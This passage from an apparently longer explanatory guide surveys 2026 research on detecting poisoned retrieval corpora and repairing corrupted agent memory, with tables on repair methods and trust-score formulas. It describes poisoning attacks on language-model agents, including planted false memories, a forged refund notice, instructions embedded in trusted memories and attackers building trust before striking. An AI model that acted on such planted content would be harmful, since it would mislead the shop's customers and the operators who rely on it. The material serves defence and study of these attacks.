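Both systems need somebody to notice the wrong answer first. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no such report. It looks for words that strongly influence the model's answer in several retrieved documents at once. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of ordinary searches. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, so an alarm is a reason to investigate, but not to delete anything. The researchers also re-ran RAGForensics with three small models, and it detected 85 to 99% of attacks.

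Deleting a whole passage can also remove good text. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces an error to the exact words that caused it. Its system logs the question and the retrieved text for every answer. After a complaint, it masks suspicious stretches of that text and reruns the model to see whether the error disappears. If an attacker had changed one sentence on the shop's help page, the operator could correct that sentence and keep the rest. This works only if the system was already logging when the error occurred.

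### Withdrawing what the agent derived

Taint tracking passes an untrusted label along links from one note to the next, and the same links can also be used to withdraw false information. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records which memories, claims, plans and actions each step relied on. Starting from a faulty memory, the software follows these links forward and marks everything it reaches. It keeps any marked step that also has support from an unaffected source. It then deletes the faulty memory, quarantines unsupported notes that repeat its details, and reruns only the steps that affect the answer.

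The researchers tested this on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. The faulty memories were planted, stale, taken from another user's records or distorted by summarising. The table shows how many answers were correct after the repair, and how many stayed correct when the agent received the last message again with the repaired memory. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

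| Repair method | Correct after repair (of 150) | Still correct on reuse | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 61 | 49 | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the retrieved memories | 51 | 29 | 79% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 116 | 102 | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links, rerun selected steps | 128 | 94 | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, rerun every step | 126 | 117 | 100% | 24.0 |

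Following the links and rerunning selected steps repaired the most answers, but fewer of those repairs lasted than when a language model planned them. Rerunning every step produced the most lasting repairs but cost about four times as much. The selective method was weakest on stale memories, where the failure returned in 78% of the cases it had repaired, probably because deleting an old value does not put the new one into memory. So when the refund agent withdraws a stale rule, it should also look up the current one.

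The test provides little evidence about how well the software handles notes derived from a bad memory. The software examined 143 such notes, of which 141 passed the check for independent support, and quarantined none. The check is lenient because a note needs only one unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of its content. A note reading "online orders have 60 days" could pass because a genuine page confirms that the shop takes online orders. The researchers also told every method which memories were faulty. Software cannot recall an email or a refund that has already gone out, so staff have to find those in the log and correct them separately.

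Agents often damage their own memory when they clean it up. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted false memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, then gave each agent a general request to repair its memory. The agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but did so without losing any required good memory in only 56.1%. With one memory system, A-MEM, the success rate ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the agent software and the model. Operators should therefore check that the bad entry has gone and also compare the memory before and after a clean-up.

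Deleting memories by origin is more reliable than searching them for suspicious wording. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory commands, compares seven clean-up procedures on a benchmark by the same developers. Purging everything from untrusted sources did best, with a recovery score of 0.64. A set of detectors that look for attack phrases and leaked secrets scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing. None of the non-destructive procedures could remove a planted instruction embedded in an otherwise true memory from a trusted source. *memorywire* quarantines such entries so that a person can separate the instruction from the true content.

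### Rebuilding memory from a log

An agent that keeps rewriting its notes can also corrupt them gradually, with no single entry to withdraw. "I like mild spicy food" might become "likes spicy food" and later "loves very spicy food". In March 2026, Lam and colleagues proposed the Stability and Safety Governed Memory framework, or SSGM, to limit this gradual corruption. The proposal includes no experiments.

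SSGM keeps an active memory, which the agent uses and can change, and an append-only log of raw observations. Before an update enters the active memory, software checks it against a set of protected core facts and rejects it if it contradicts them. At regular intervals, the system corrects the active memory by replaying the log.

The framework measures drift as 1 minus the similarity between the vector for the current memory and the vector for the true record, so identical meanings score 0. Suppose each rewrite adds at most *ε* to the drift. After *T* rewrites without any correction, the drift can reach *Tε*. If the system rebuilds the memory every *N* rewrites,

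expected drift ≤ *Nε* + the error left by the rebuild.

With *ε* = 0.001, a thousand uncorrected rewrites could add up to a drift of 1. Rebuilding after every 50 rewrites would limit the drift to 0.05 plus the leftover error, however long the agent runs.

The bound assumes that no rewrite adds more than *ε* and that the error after a rebuild stays below a fixed limit. The first assumption fails for most attacks, because one planted sentence can change a rule completely. If *ε* is the distance between consecutive versions, errors can also add up faster than the formula allows. Two rewrites that each move the meaning by 0.01 in the same direction produce a drift of almost 0.04, because this distance grows roughly with the square of the angle between the vectors.

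The second assumption requires both the log and the rebuild to be accurate. A language model that misread an email the first time may misread it again. The log also records what the agent observed, whether or not it was true. It therefore still contains the forged refund notice, and a replay could restore the 60-day rule after somebody had withdrawn it. To prevent this, the operator can add an entry to the log that names the withdrawn claim, and have every rebuild skip claims withdrawn this way.

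### When protection blocks a true change

If "refund within 30 days" is a protected fact, SSGM's check rejects a forged notice that changes the limit to 60 days. Like other checks for contradictions, it also rejects a genuine notice of the same change, because it ignores who issued the notice. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a user who moves, but leave open how software could tell drift from a real update. The check will also reject corrections to any false claim that enters the protected set.

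Storing dates removes part of the conflict, because "30 days for orders before 1 June" and "60 days for orders from 1 June" can both be true. But if the old rule has no end date, the new one still contradicts it. The shop therefore needs a separate process for changing protected facts, which lets the person responsible for refund terms end the old rule and start the new one in a single step. The agent should not be able to use this process, but it can report the contradiction instead of silently discarding the notice.

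### Expiry, decay and rechecking

An operator can also look for outdated claims before anyone complains. The three usual methods react to different things.

| Method | What triggers it | Effect on an old true rule | Effect on an old false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The date in the record | Removes it if the date was wrong | Keeps it until the date |
| Gradual decay | Time since the last update or use | Lowers confidence | Lowers confidence equally |
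| Rechecking | A schedule or a new contradiction | Confirms it | Exposes it, if the source is right |

Expiry dates suit temporary rules if they are stored with the rules. Chen and colleagues describe a supplier's document with payment details valid only until 30 June. An agent stores the details without the date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. Storing the date in its own field prevents this only if the software checks it before each use. Most permanent rules have no known end date, so an expiry date for them is a guess.

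Singh's Nous uses gradual decay. If nothing updates a belief with probability *p* for *t* days, and there are *k* possible values, the probability becomes

*λ*<sup>*t*</sup>*p* + (1 − *λ*<sup>*t*</sup>)/*k*,

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed. With two possible values and *λ* = 0.99, a belief of 97% falls to 85% after 30 days and 58% after 180. These figures are the same whether the belief is true or false.

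Decay also never changes which value is most probable, so an agent that answers with the most probable value will keep giving the same wrong answer, only with less confidence. Decay does make the belief easier to overturn. After 180 days, a single report with a likelihood ratio of 4 would be enough, whether it was genuine or forged. The main tests of Nous never triggered its decay, and Singh says they provide no evidence for or against it.

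In SSGM, a memory decays according to the time since the agent last retrieved it. A false refund rule that customers ask about every day would barely decay, while a correct rule about a rare kind of order would keep decaying.

Rechecking is the only one of these methods that brings in new evidence. The work it takes depends on how often the agent does it. If a rule changes at a random time and the agent checks every 30 days, it will use the old rule for 15 days on average, while a weekly check cuts this to 3.5 days. The agent has to check the issuer's own record, because pages that copied the old rule will still repeat it. Decay can still help the agent decide which claims to recheck first, as long as low confidence triggers a check rather than automatic deletion.

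### How fast a source should lose and regain trust

Once the operator has traced a false claim, the source that introduced it should lose trust. SuperLocalMemory, by Bhardwaj, updates each agent's trust score after every signal about its behaviour:

new trust = old trust + *δ* / (1 + 0.01*n*),

where *δ* is the size of the signal and *n* is the number of signals so far. An agent whose score is below 0.3 can no longer write or delete memories. Bad signals are larger than good ones, but not by much. The table shows how many good signals offset one bad one, leaving aside the slow growth of *n*.

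| Bad signal | Consistent writes (+0.01 each) | Verified recalls (+0.015 each) | Low-error signals (+0.02 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory write (−0.02) | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Sudden burst of activity (−0.025) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Flagged content (−0.03) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Later signals count for slightly less, so a new agent needs a fourth consistent write to recover fully from one flagged item. But an agent could still stay close to full trust by following each contradictory write with three consistent ones, even though a quarter of what it wrote would be false.

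Every agent starts with a trust score of 1.0, so a newcomer has as much authority as an agent with a long, clean record. A newcomer's score would fall below 0.3 after 27 flagged items in a row. An agent with 100 good signals would need 53, assuming trust is capped at 1, because the larger *n* halves the effect of each signal. This gives an attacker a reason to behave well first. The published tests do not measure this starting point because they used a different formula that starts agents at 0.667.

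A designer can set the ratio from the share of false claims that is tolerable. If a share *s* of a source's claims is false and the system detects all of them, trust falls on average only when

bad signal / good signal > (1 − *s*) / *s*.

If a bad signal weighs twice as much as a good one, a source loses trust only when it is wrong more than a third of the time. To reduce trust in any source that is wrong more than 5% of the time, a bad signal must weigh 19 times as much as a good one, or about twice that if the system detects only half of the false claims. With weights this high, wrongly marking one claim as false seriously damages trust in its source, so only confirmed errors should count.

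The right response also depends on the reason for the error. The manager who announced the 30-day rule was right at the time and should lose no trust when the rule changes. But if an attacker takes over the manager's account, the shop should suspend it at once, because waiting for 27 bad signals would be far too slow. SuperLocalMemory stores each memory with the trust score its writer had at the time, so anything the attacker wrote before the suspension would still carry a high score. The shop would have to quarantine those entries and recheck them before restoring the account's right to announce changes.
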